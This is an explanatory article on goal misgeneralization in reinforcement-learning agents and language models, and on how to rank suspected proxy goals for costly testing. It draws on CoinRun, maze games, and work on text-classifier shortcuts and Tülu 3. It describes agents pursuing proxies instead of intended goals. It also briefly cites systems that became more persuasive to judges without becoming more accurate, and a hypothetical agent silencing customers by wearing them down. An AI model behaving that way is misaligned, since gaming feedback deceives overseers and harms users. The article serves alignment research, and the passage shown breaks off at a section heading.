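# Choosing which suspected proxy goals of a trained agent to test first

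## Why candidate proxy features have to be ranked before testing

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward signal scores the results, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers choose the reward to match an *intended goal*, meaning what they want the agent to bring about. But other features of the training environment usually accompany that goal, and an agent that pursues one of them can earn the same reward. The difference shows only in situations where pursuing the feature does not achieve the goal. Researchers can build such situations on purpose, but this takes time and money, and the list of suspect features is often long, so they have to decide which to test first.

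The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent in levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

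Counting only coins would have missed much of this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude script that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way, so the agent's score is little evidence that it had half learned the goal. Its small advantage over the script plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

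Saying that the agent ignores the coin may overstate what it perceives. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second program to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for help. When this program received the raw image, it requested help only if the coin was present. When it received the agent's internal features instead, it requested help near ledges, and more often if the coin was absent. The agent's network had probably never learned to represent the coin.

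Here, "reaching the right-hand end" is a *candidate*, meaning a feature that accompanied the intended goal in training and that the agent may be pursuing instead. Moving the coin was a *decorrelation test*, which runs the agent in situations where the candidate and the intended goal call for different behaviour. The result was *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent rewarded for the intended goal in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

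One such test rarely settles which feature an agent is pursuing. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall, next to where the coin used to be, or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. This favours the second explanation. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the same trained system had learned different features.

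### Why good behaviour in training does not settle the question

In the CoinRun agent's training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so running right and fetching the coin required the same moves and earned the same reward. Even a perfect training score was consistent with both goals, so the designers could not have told from the scores which one the agent had learned.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this point precise. In its example, a mouse searches a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a candidate. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese. Training in such a level can never discourage a mouse that takes the best route to the corner, because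 that mouse also does as well as possible on the cheese. A *distinguishing situation* is one in which pursuing the candidate leads to worse results on the intended goal. Moving the cheese does not always produce one. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, the mouse collects it anyway, as the CoinRun agent collected many of its coins.

A few distinguishing levels in training may not help either. Suppose that the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1 and that a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the candidate perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.001 (an invented figure), a training run that ends within 0.001 of the optimum may produce this agent. If a fraction β of the deployment levels are distinguishing and the agent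 loses more than C in each, its average loss there exceeds βC, which can be large. This shows only that training can produce such an agent. In practice, a few distinguishing levels sometimes help, as in CoinRun, where random coin positions in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a similar result for goals that agree throughout training. Their example is a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the data equally well. The two goals give different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally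 in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

This argument relies heavily on the premise of indifference, but real training methods are not indifferent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this kind of argument shows only that both outcomes can occur, and that the biases of the network and the training algorithm will typically make one of them much more likely. It might therefore be possible to predict the goal without testing.

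The evidence for that hope is mixed. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result, and also that changing only the random seed in training could switch the preference to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They also fitted one score per object for each agent. These scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although the agents had never had to choose between such pairs in training.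 So the goals that training leaves open are not random, and a guess about them can be better than chance, though it can still be wrong about a particular agent.

More observation of the same kind also has limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what can be inferred from an agent's past behaviour alone about its behaviour in unseen environments, assuming the agent is guided by a world model.

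### Two failures with a similar appearance

An agent can also go wrong because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. The report cites an experiment in which AI systems trained on feedback about their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. In CoinRun the reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. A misgeneralizing agent scores badly on its own training reward once the situation changes, whereas an agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on that reward while it misbehaves. A decorrelation test can therefore often use the training reward as its measure, provided someone has first checked that the reward is sound.

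The other failure is a loss of competence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which a partner bot often demonstrated during training. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they restored the view and gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far below what random movement would have earned. Only the second case is goal misgeneralization. If a test situation is so strange that the agent merely flounders, a low score is not evidence for or against the candidate.

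### Why nobody can test every candidate

Candidates are easy to name because any feature that stayed constant during training qualifies. Shah and colleagues give a few examples for systems trained in recent years: no major world war is going on, clean water is cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. They leave open what fraction of such features would lead to misgeneralization if they changed.

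A language model can now generate the list of candidate proxy features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) showed this for text classifiers, which are not agents but are prone to the same kind of shortcut. Its system proposed 625 candidate shortcuts for judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and 1,695 for spotting toxic comments. Removing duplicates and faulty descriptions left 172 and 223. Statistical filters and a score for association with the correct label then cut each list to ten. Only these went on to the resource-intensive step, in which a language model rewrote texts to remove the suspected feature while keeping the relevant meaning, to test whether the classifier's answer shifted. On the sentence task, nine of the ten shortcuts passed this check for one classifier, BERT, and six for another, RoBERTa.

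The top-scoring candidate on the sentence task failed for both. It paired a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second, and it had the strongest association with its label of all ten. Correlation in the data therefore does not establish that the model relies on a feature, though this example may be weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictory pairs, so it may have failed because there were too few examples. Removing it lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 percentage points on average, about as much as for some features that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava also did not run the resource-intensive step on the candidates that their filters had discarded, so we can't tell from the high pass rate how many of those were real shortcuts.

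To test whether an agent pursues a proxy feature, investigators may need a new environment in which the feature and the intended goal separate. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report prices from about $20,000 for a replica of a website to around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Investigators must also determine whether the agent achieved the intended goal in each run, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the automatic reward used in training may be unreliable in the rare situations the test creates. If an agent reaches the intended goal by accident more than half the time, as in CoinRun, investigators can detect the proxy goal only by comparing success rates over many attempts. Fifty thousand attempts are easy in a video game but impractical for a robot in a hospital. If the question concerns the training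 method rather than one finished agent, investigators must also train several agents, which takes about 30 hours of processor time each even for CoinRun.

Sometimes none of this applies, and ranking would be wasted effort. With a dozen candidates and a simulator that can be edited at will, deciding on an order would take longer than running the tests. Brown and Young could edit their mazes this way, so they tested every pair of their 24 objects, which took 276 environments with 100 episodes in each, or 27,600 short episodes per agent.

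An editable simulator also makes it possible to search for revealing levels without a list of candidates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels chosen by a program that keeps looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This search tends to find levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one. The agents misgeneralized less than those from standard training, though some still did. The method works only if the program can generate such levels and the reward in them is trustworthy, and these conditions are often hard to meet when tests take a lot of resources.

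### Four criteria and an order of work

When there are many suspected proxy goals and the tests take substantial resources, four considerations affect which to test first. In a hypothetical example, an agent answers customer complaints. Its designers want it to solve customers' problems, but they suspect it instead aims to get them to stop writing.

- *Closeness in training.* The more reliably customers fell silent just when their problems were solved, the less the reward could discourage an agent from aiming at silence.
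- *Likelihood that a network adopts the feature.* Networks tend to pick up what they can easily detect in their input, and the end of a conversation is much easier to detect than a solved problem.
- *Harm.* An agent that silences customers by wearing them down does more damage than one that has merely become attached to a polite closing phrase.
- *Cost and realism of the test.* Interviewing real customers afterwards is slow, while a simulated customer may be so crude that the agent's behaviour towards it is a poor guide to deployment.

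Researchers have studied these considerations one at a time, but apparently none has studied a complete ranking procedure, so the order of steps given here rests more on reasoning than on evidence. It makes sense to begin with the steps that take the least effort. Investigators first state each candidate precisely, since "move right" and "go to the wall" need different tests, and measure how closely it tracked the goal in the training data. They then judge whether the network could represent the feature and would favour it, and collect whatever evidence they can get from the trained agent and similar models without building a new environment. Next, they estimate how much harm each candidate could do, how much effort each test would take and how realistic it would be, and they rank the candidates using all of this information. After the first decorrelation tests, they revise the remaining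 estimates. They also devote some of the testing to candidates near the bottom of the list, because they would otherwise not notice if they had ranked one too low.

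## Stating each candidate and measuring how closely it tracked the goal in training

Suspicions about an agent usually start vague. For example, someone watches a trained mouse run a few mazes and says that it likes corners. Nobody can measure how closely "likes corners" tracked the cheese in training, because the phrase doesn't specify which corner, what the mouse does there, or what it does if a wall blocks the way.

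### From a hunch to a rule

A candidate can be measured once it is stated as a rule that determines what the agent would do in any situation. One way is to write the candidate as a reward function, a list of events and the points each one earns, and then work out how an agent would collect the most points. For the corner-seeking mouse, Abdel Sadek and colleagues award one point the first time it enters the top-left corner of the maze. Points count for slightly less the later they come, so the best policy in any maze is to take the shortest route to that corner.

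This rule still has gaps. Once the mouse has its point, it has nothing more to gain, so it might sit still or wander onto the cheese. If walls seal off the corner, every policy scores zero and the rule predicts nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues settle such cases by defining a level as distinguishing if at least one policy is best for the candidate but worse for the intended goal. A maze with a sealed corner and reachable cheese is therefore distinguishing. This definition suits a worst-case proof but is little help in predicting what a real mouse would do. An investigator who wants a prediction might also assume that the mouse goes as near to the corner as it can, which may be wrong but can be tested.

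For text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model write each suspected shortcut as a single line of code that returns true or false for any text. Their system runs the line on the examples that suggested the shortcut, and a second language model checks whether the results match the shortcut's description in words. If they don't, the first model rewrites the code. A single line of code cannot capture topic, style or other matters of meaning, so the method cannot find shortcuts that depend on them.

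Candidates can also be hard to state precisely for agents outside simulators. A maze program stores the coordinates of every corner, but "get customers to stop writing", the candidate suspected in the hypothetical complaints agent, is harder to define. Someone has to decide how many days of silence count as stopping, whether a phone call breaks the silence, and whether the agent may close the conversation itself. Each choice gives a slightly different candidate, which may have tracked the goal more or less closely, so writing down two or three versions is often better than forcing a single one.

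### Merging candidates that never disagree

Stating candidates precisely makes the list longer, and some of the additions are redundant. Two candidates need only one test if they call for the same behaviour in every situation the agent will meet in deployment. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "move right" and "go to the end wall" always call for the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues could separate them only by making the wall permeable. Someone who will only ever run the agent in levels with solid walls can treat them as one candidate, unless they also want to know what the training algorithm produced.

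Langosco and colleagues draw on work by Amin and Singh about inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Some reward functions are written differently but cannot be told apart by any experiment. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Other reward functions agree in all the situations observed so far but would call for different behaviour elsewhere. Merging candidates of the first kind is always safe, but merging those of the second kind is safe only as long as the situations that separate them do not arise in deployment. It therefore makes sense to record which candidates were merged and why.

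The comparison that decides whether to merge two candidates must use deployment situations. Ravuru and Srivastava merge two rules if they are similar in wording and code and are also true of nearly the same training texts. They measure this overlap as the number of texts for which both rules are true, divided by the number for which at least one is. The overlap requirement keeps them from merging rules that sound alike but are true of different texts. For an agent, however, overlap in training can be misleading. The coin was at the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level, so a merge based on those levels would combine the candidate goal of reaching the right-hand end with the intended goal of reaching the coin.

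### Features pursued for themselves, cues and useful means

An agent may head for a feature because it pursues the feature for its own sake, because the feature usually shows where the goal is, or because it needs the feature to reach the goal. These three cases can look identical in training but lead to different failures.

In Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. Collecting keys helped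 the agent in training, so a list of candidate proxy goals that included only accidental features would have missed it.

Language models can show a milder form of the same thing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a small maze and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Chance alone would give about half, since each step on a grid takes the agent either nearer to the key or further from it.

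In another maze, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but with only about a hundred pairs of runs, a difference this size could easily be chance. The results are better evidence that the agent is drawn to the key than that the key makes it less likely to reach the goal.

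The agent left the useless key alone in 83% of the runs without a door, so "the agent wants keys" is a poor summary of these results. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not consistently set that association aside to follow its instructions. If so, the agent overvalues the key as a means because of what it learned elsewhere. A more exact candidate might be "picks up a key if the detour is short, whether or not a door needs it", which investigators could test by moving the key progressively further from the path.

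It is hard to tell whether an agent pursues something as a goal or uses it only as a cue for the goal. An agent that used CoinRun's end wall only as a sign of the coin should turn back when it sees the coin elsewhere. The trained agent did not turn back, but its network had probably never learned to represent the coin. The test works only if the agent can recognise the goal, which investigators have to check separately.

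It therefore helps to write the three versions as separate rules with different predictions. If the door is removed, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake collects the key every time, while one that uses keys only to open doors leaves it alone. If the key is in a dead end and the goal is in view, an agent that uses keys to locate the goal has no reason to enter the dead end.

### Why a correlation coefficient misleads

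The correlation between a candidate feature and the goal across training episodes is an obvious measure of closeness, but it is undefined when the feature never varies. The coefficient divides the covariance of the two by the product of their standard deviations, and if the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, the standard deviation of "the coin is at the end" is zero. The measure therefore cannot be used for the candidates that training had no chance to discourage.

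The correlation also depends on things that have little to do with the candidate, such as the agent's overall success rate. Suppose that in a log of 10,000 conversations between the complaints agent and its customers, every customer with a solved problem fell silent, and so did ten customers whose problems were unsolved. If the agent solved 5,000 problems and 4,990 customers kept writing, the correlation between silence and a solved problem is 0.998. If the agent solved 9,980 problems and only ten customers kept writing, the correlation is 0.71, even though silence still wrongly indicated a solved problem in just ten conversations.

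A more serious fault is that a log records only what the agent did. Suppose the agent solved a customer's problem and the customer fell silent, but an evasive answer would have produced silence sooner. The feature (silence) and the goal (solving the problem) appear together in the log, even though an agent that aimed at silence would have served the customer worse. The measure should therefore depend on whether pursuing the feature in that situation would have reduced reward, regardless of what the agent did.

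Measures of association designed for text have related problems. Ravuru and Srivastava use the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when a feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In two collections of film reviews, they found words that strongly indicated whether a review was positive or negative, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these words occurred often enough for the rewriting test, and removing them barely changed the classifier's answers. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words correlate with the label by expressing the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. A high odds ratio therefore did not distinguish a shortcut from the task. They ran this check on only one trained model, so it is more an illustration than a general finding.

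The *distinguishing rate* avoids most of these faults. It is the share of situations in training or deployment that are distinguishing for a given candidate. It is zero if the feature and the goal never diverge, it does not depend on how often the agent succeeds, and it is based on what pursuing the feature would have led to.

For a text classifier, the nearest counterpart is the share of examples in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. This is how often the cue occurs multiplied by how often it is wrong when it does. A cue that is right 80% of the time gives a rate of 0.2% if it occurs in 1% of the texts, and 8% if it occurs in 40%. A low rate can therefore mean either that the cue tracked the label closely or that it was rare. Investigators should record separately how often a candidate comes into play and how often it then conflicts with the goal.

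### When distinguishing situations are too rare to matter

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is the main theoretical reason to care about this rate. It builds on the bound already given: if rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the candidate perfectly loses at most α in average reward. Because training is imperfect, the theorem assumes only that the final policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best pursues the candidate as well as possible in every level, and this policy can do badly in deployment.

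The proof constructs such a policy level by level, since a policy may behave differently in different levels. In each distinguishing level, the policy pursues the candidate perfectly in a way that does badly on the intended goal. In every other level, it may pursue the candidate perfectly in any way. This policy loses at most α on average in training, which is within the slack because α ≤ ε.

In the worst case, the policy's loss is 1 in every distinguishing level. If its average loss in these levels is L, its overall loss is αL, which stays within the slack as long as αL ≤ ε. In CoinRun, for example, the misgeneralizing agent still got about 59% of randomly placed coins, so with random placement in 2% of training levels, running right would lose roughly 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of the reward. Random placement in 2% of levels still improved the agent's behaviour greatly, which suggests that training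 can respond to quite small differences in reward.

Investigators rarely know the slack, because they rarely know the best possible reward. In a simple maze, a program can compute the best possible reward from the shortest route. In other environments, repeated training runs give a lower bound on the slack. If five runs with identical settings end with average rewards between 0.95 and 0.97, then the worst of them is at least 0.02 below the best possible. If pursuing a candidate goal would have lowered the average reward by 0.0004, that loss is far too small to detect among differences of that size.

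The theorem does not give a safe level of α. When α exceeds the slack, an agent that always pursues the candidate may score too low to count as near-optimal, but an agent that pursues it in only some of the distinguishing situations and acts correctly in the rest may still score high enough. A low α does not by itself make the candidate likely, and networks sometimes prefer a less predictive feature that is easier to detect.

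### Thresholds found in experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how rare distinguishing levels have to be before ordinary training goes wrong. Ordinary training here means drawing levels at random from a fixed mixture. They built three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the generator that makes mostly distinguishing levels.

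In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner except in the distinguishing levels, where it can be anywhere. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and dish normally share a square, and the candidate is "go to the dish". The third game, a version of Keys and Chests, has 3 keys and 10 chests in the normal levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. The separation is only approximate in this game, because an agent that values keys for themselves loses a little even in the normal levels by collecting some keys too early.

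| Game | Candidate | Share of distinguishing levels that was enough | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | go to the top-left corner | about 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys for their own sake | about 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | about 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| CoinRun | run to the right-hand end | 2%, the smallest share tried | Langosco and colleagues |

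The 2% figure for CoinRun is only an upper limit, because Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2%. A smaller share might have been enough.

The threshold differs tenfold between games with the same grid size and similar networks, which makes a general cutoff doubtful. Further experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it also varies within a single game, and that longer training lowers it somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training, the agents still misgeneralized after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. This fits the theorem, because more training should reduce the slack. At still lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not stop the misgeneralization.

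How the game presents the feature also mattered. The agent's input is a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six grids marked the dish's position and one marked the cheese's. With a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares, but adding more grids made it much less robust. Two candidates with the same distinguishing rate can therefore carry quite different risks.

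The kind of distinguishing level also matters. In one variation of Cheese in the Corner, the cheese in the distinguishing levels appeared only within a square region around the corner. When the cheese could later be anywhere in the maze, agents from ordinary training scored low, whatever the region's size. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in an earlier maze game, where they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

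This result shows how much the rate depends on the wording of the candidate. Many of those levels are distinguishing for "go to the exact corner", but hardly any are for "go to the upper-right part of the maze and look around", because the cheese is always close by and the agent loses at most a few steps. An investigator who had written down only the first version would have found a high rate and been reassured by it.

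These figures don't establish a universal cutoff. In all three maze games, including distinguishing levels at a rate of 0.1% did not prevent misgeneralization at the usual length of training, so a rate that low is a good reason to keep a candidate high on the list. A rate of several percent is only weak reassurance, since it was still too low to prevent misgeneralization in two of the games.

### Estimating the rate

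When designers control the level generator, they may be able to read the rate from its settings. Otherwise they sample training episodes and check each one. The check can be as crude as asking whether the cheese is somewhere other than the corner, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, although this also counts levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese and no policy can earn reward. About 7% of the levels from their generator for distinguishing levels were unsolvable, so when distinguishing levels nominally made up 10% of training levels, only the solvable ones, about 9.3% of training levels, could influence the agent.

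Suppose a check of 50,000 episodes finds 40 that are distinguishing for a candidate. The estimated rate is 40 / 50,000 = 0.0008, with a 95% interval from about 0.0006 to 0.0011. If pursuing the candidate would have lost half the reward in each of these 40 episodes, the average loss in training would have been 0.0004 of an episode's reward.

Suppose a human reviewer has to read each episode, gets through 3,000, and finds no distinguishing ones. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the probability of finding none in 3,000 independent episodes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so 0.001 is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives a good approximation of this bound. The candidate with no cases in 3,000 may therefore have had a higher rate than the one with 40 in 50,000, so this evidence doesn't establish that it was the closer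 match. Lowering the bound to 0.0001 would require reading about 30,000 episodes without finding a case.

These calculations assume that the check catches every distinguishing episode. A reviewer who notices only half of them will report half the true rate. Planting known cases among the episodes would show how many the reviewer misses. The calculations also assume that the episodes are independent. If all 40 cases came from a single faulty level that recurred in training, the agent could have learned an exception for that level and pursued the candidate everywhere else.

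The sample should come from the episodes the agent played. If a program selected the levels where the agent fell furthest short, the agent will usually have played more distinguishing levels than the generator's settings would indicate.

### Why perfect matches all tie

The distinguishing rate cannot rank candidates that always coincided with the goal in training, because it is zero for all of them. This is true of features of the game, like CoinRun's end wall, and of background conditions, like the absence of a major war.

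More candidates are often tied than it first appears. If the slack is at least 0.02, a candidate with an average shortfall of 0.0004 in training is practically as undisturbed as one with no shortfall. Sorting candidates by the fourth decimal of their rates would therefore give a false sense of precision. A more sensible approach is to sort them into three broad groups, according to whether their average shortfall in training was far below the slack, close to it, or well above it. Ordering the candidates within each group requires other evidence.

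Even so, the rate can be used to move some candidates down the list with little effort. If pursuing a feature would have lost substantial reward in a third of all training episodes, and those episodes were varied, the agent had many chances to learn the difference between the feature and the goal.

### Counting in the training data of language models

Developers turn a language model from a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on many separate collections of examples, a stage known as post-training. Each collection has its own accidental regularities, and there is no level generator whose settings someone could read to find them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) counted such regularities in the data for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

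The simplest method is to search the training data for words. The trained model sometimes answers formally worded questions with computer code that nobody asked for, which suggests the candidate "formal wording calls for code". The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these occurrences are in one collection of coding exercises. At most about 300 occurrences, or roughly 0.03% of the 940,000 training examples, could therefore be evidence against the candidate, and some of those may also concern code.

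Formatting can be counted in the same way. In one mathematics collection, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics collections. In that same collection, 65% of the answers use a Python algebra tool that is unavailable to the model after deployment. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their content. The model then tried to use the tool 50% more often and gave fewer correct answers because it made up the tool's results.

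Word searches fail when the feature is something like tone. Murray and colleagues therefore built TURF, a program that starts from a faulty answer and looks for its source in the training data. A language model first describes every training prompt and every training answer in ten short phrases each. TURF groups the phrases about prompts into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. It then picks the phrases that best describe what is wrong with the faulty answer, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers, and counts which features their prompts share. For the unwanted code, the prompts had formal and elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 cases.

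That count shows how common the feature is among examples with the behaviour, whereas a distinguishing rate depends on how often the feature occurs when the behaviour is wrong. An investigator could use TURF's descriptions and clusters to estimate this rate by taking all prompts in the cluster for formal vocabulary and counting those whose correct answer contains no code. TURF also starts from a failure that someone has already seen, while a ranking has to cover candidates that nobody has tested yet.

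A pattern can affect a model even if it makes up a tiny share of the training data. Only 220 of Tülu 3's training prompts (0.02%) cover who made it, but the model sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2. About 250 prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the training answers correctly reject the premise. Rejecting any question of this form was right every time in those examples, but the trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. This is the reason for recording how often a candidate applies separately from how often it then fails.

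Murray and colleagues directly tested how counterexamples affect this last pattern. They trained several models, varying the number of false invention questions and of true ones with correct answers. Adding true questions or removing false ones made the models less likely to reject true facts, and all the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This agrees with the maze experiments, where more distinguishing levels also weakened the pursuit of the candidate.

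Another pattern suggests that there may be no sharp threshold when a model learns by imitation. After mathematics questions in two numbered parts, 93% of the training answers end with the phrase "I hope it is correct", in more than 100,000 examples. The model learned the habit even though thousands of answers lack the phrase. When Murray and colleagues varied the mixture, the frequency of the phrase in the model's answers varied with it. Training by reward discourages a feature that lowers the reward, but a model trained to imitate examples may simply reproduce how often they contain the pattern. The phrase is also harmless, so neither the people who wrote the data nor the model's users had much reason to object to it.

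Developers usually follow this imitation stage with reinforcement learning, which could in principle remove such habits. In Tülu 3, it strengthened some and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which. The habits they measured did not generally disappear, and larger versions of the model, up to 405 billion parameters, also had them. Counts from the imitation data therefore help identify patterns the final model may have picked up, but they are unreliable for estimating how strong those patterns are.

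For an agent built on a language model, even a complete count of the post-training data may miss the relevant examples. If Arghal and colleagues are right that a general association between keys and progress drew GPT-OSS-20B to the useless key, that association could have come from any text about games in the model's pretraining data. A distinguishing rate measured only in the mazes would leave that text out.

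## Judging whether the network could represent the feature and would favour it

When all the candidates matched the intended goal in training, what is known about the network may help decide which to test first. The network can pursue a feature only if it can detect it. If it can detect both the feature and the goal, it will tend to rely on whichever is easier to detect. Earlier training may also have rewarded the feature, in which case the agent starts out valuing it.

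Each of these points needs its own evidence. The hypothetical complaints agent, for example, may be aiming for customers' silence instead of solved problems. Any language model can detect that a conversation has ended, so investigators can't rule out this candidate on the grounds that the agent couldn't detect silence. They can measure whether silence is easier to detect than a solved problem. They may also be able to use the developer's records to find out, at least partly, whether earlier training gave silence any value.

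The intended goal needs the same scrutiny as the candidate. The CoinRun agent's network had probably never learned to represent the coin, and an agent that doesn't represent the intended goal can only pursue a proxy. The complaints agent would have a similar problem if nothing in its input showed whether a refund had arrived.

### Measuring how easily a network detects a feature

Researchers usually study what a network detects by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a feature from the network's internal activations. High accuracy can overstate what the network detects. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) points to studies in which probes did at least as well on random representations as on trained ones. Results also depend on the kind of probe, because a powerful one with plenty of data can learn a feature itself, even if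 the network did nothing to make that easy.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it is. As an illustration, Alice and Bob both have the network's activations for a set of situations, but only Alice knows which situations contain the feature. She wants to send Bob a yes-or-no label for each situation in as few bits as possible.

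1. Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed, at one bit each.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, in the same way, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next block in a code based on the probe's predictions. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

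The total number of bits is the feature's description length. *EigenNoise* (2022) gives it as

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels (two here), and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice sends 800 labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits for either feature. For an easy feature, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 labels and 0.99 after 200 or more, so the other blocks take about 15, 3 and 6 bits, for a total of 124. For a hard feature, the probability is still 0.5 after 100 labels, then 0.6 after 200 and 0.9 after 400, so the other blocks take about 100, 147 and 61 bits, for a total of 408. With enough further data both probes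 might reach the same accuracy, but the hard feature takes more than three times as many bits.

*Extractability* is availability measured in this way, and a shorter code means a more extractable feature. Some earlier researchers tried to make probing stricter by shrinking the probe or its training data. Voita and Titov argue that both methods measured the strength of the regularity indirectly. They also describe a second kind of code, whose length directly includes the probe's complexity. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the block-by-block version gives much tighter estimates.

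Investigators compare a candidate with the goal by dividing the candidate's description length by the goal's. A ratio below 1 means the candidate is easier to detect than the goal. In the invented example, the easy candidate has a description length of 124 and the hard goal has one of 408, so the ratio is 0.30.

Measuring the two lengths separately requires examples in which the candidate and the goal vary separately. For a perfectly matched candidate, the training data contain no such examples, so someone has to write them. They can be short transcripts or still images, which take far less work to make than an environment in which an agent can act.

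### Early evidence from language models

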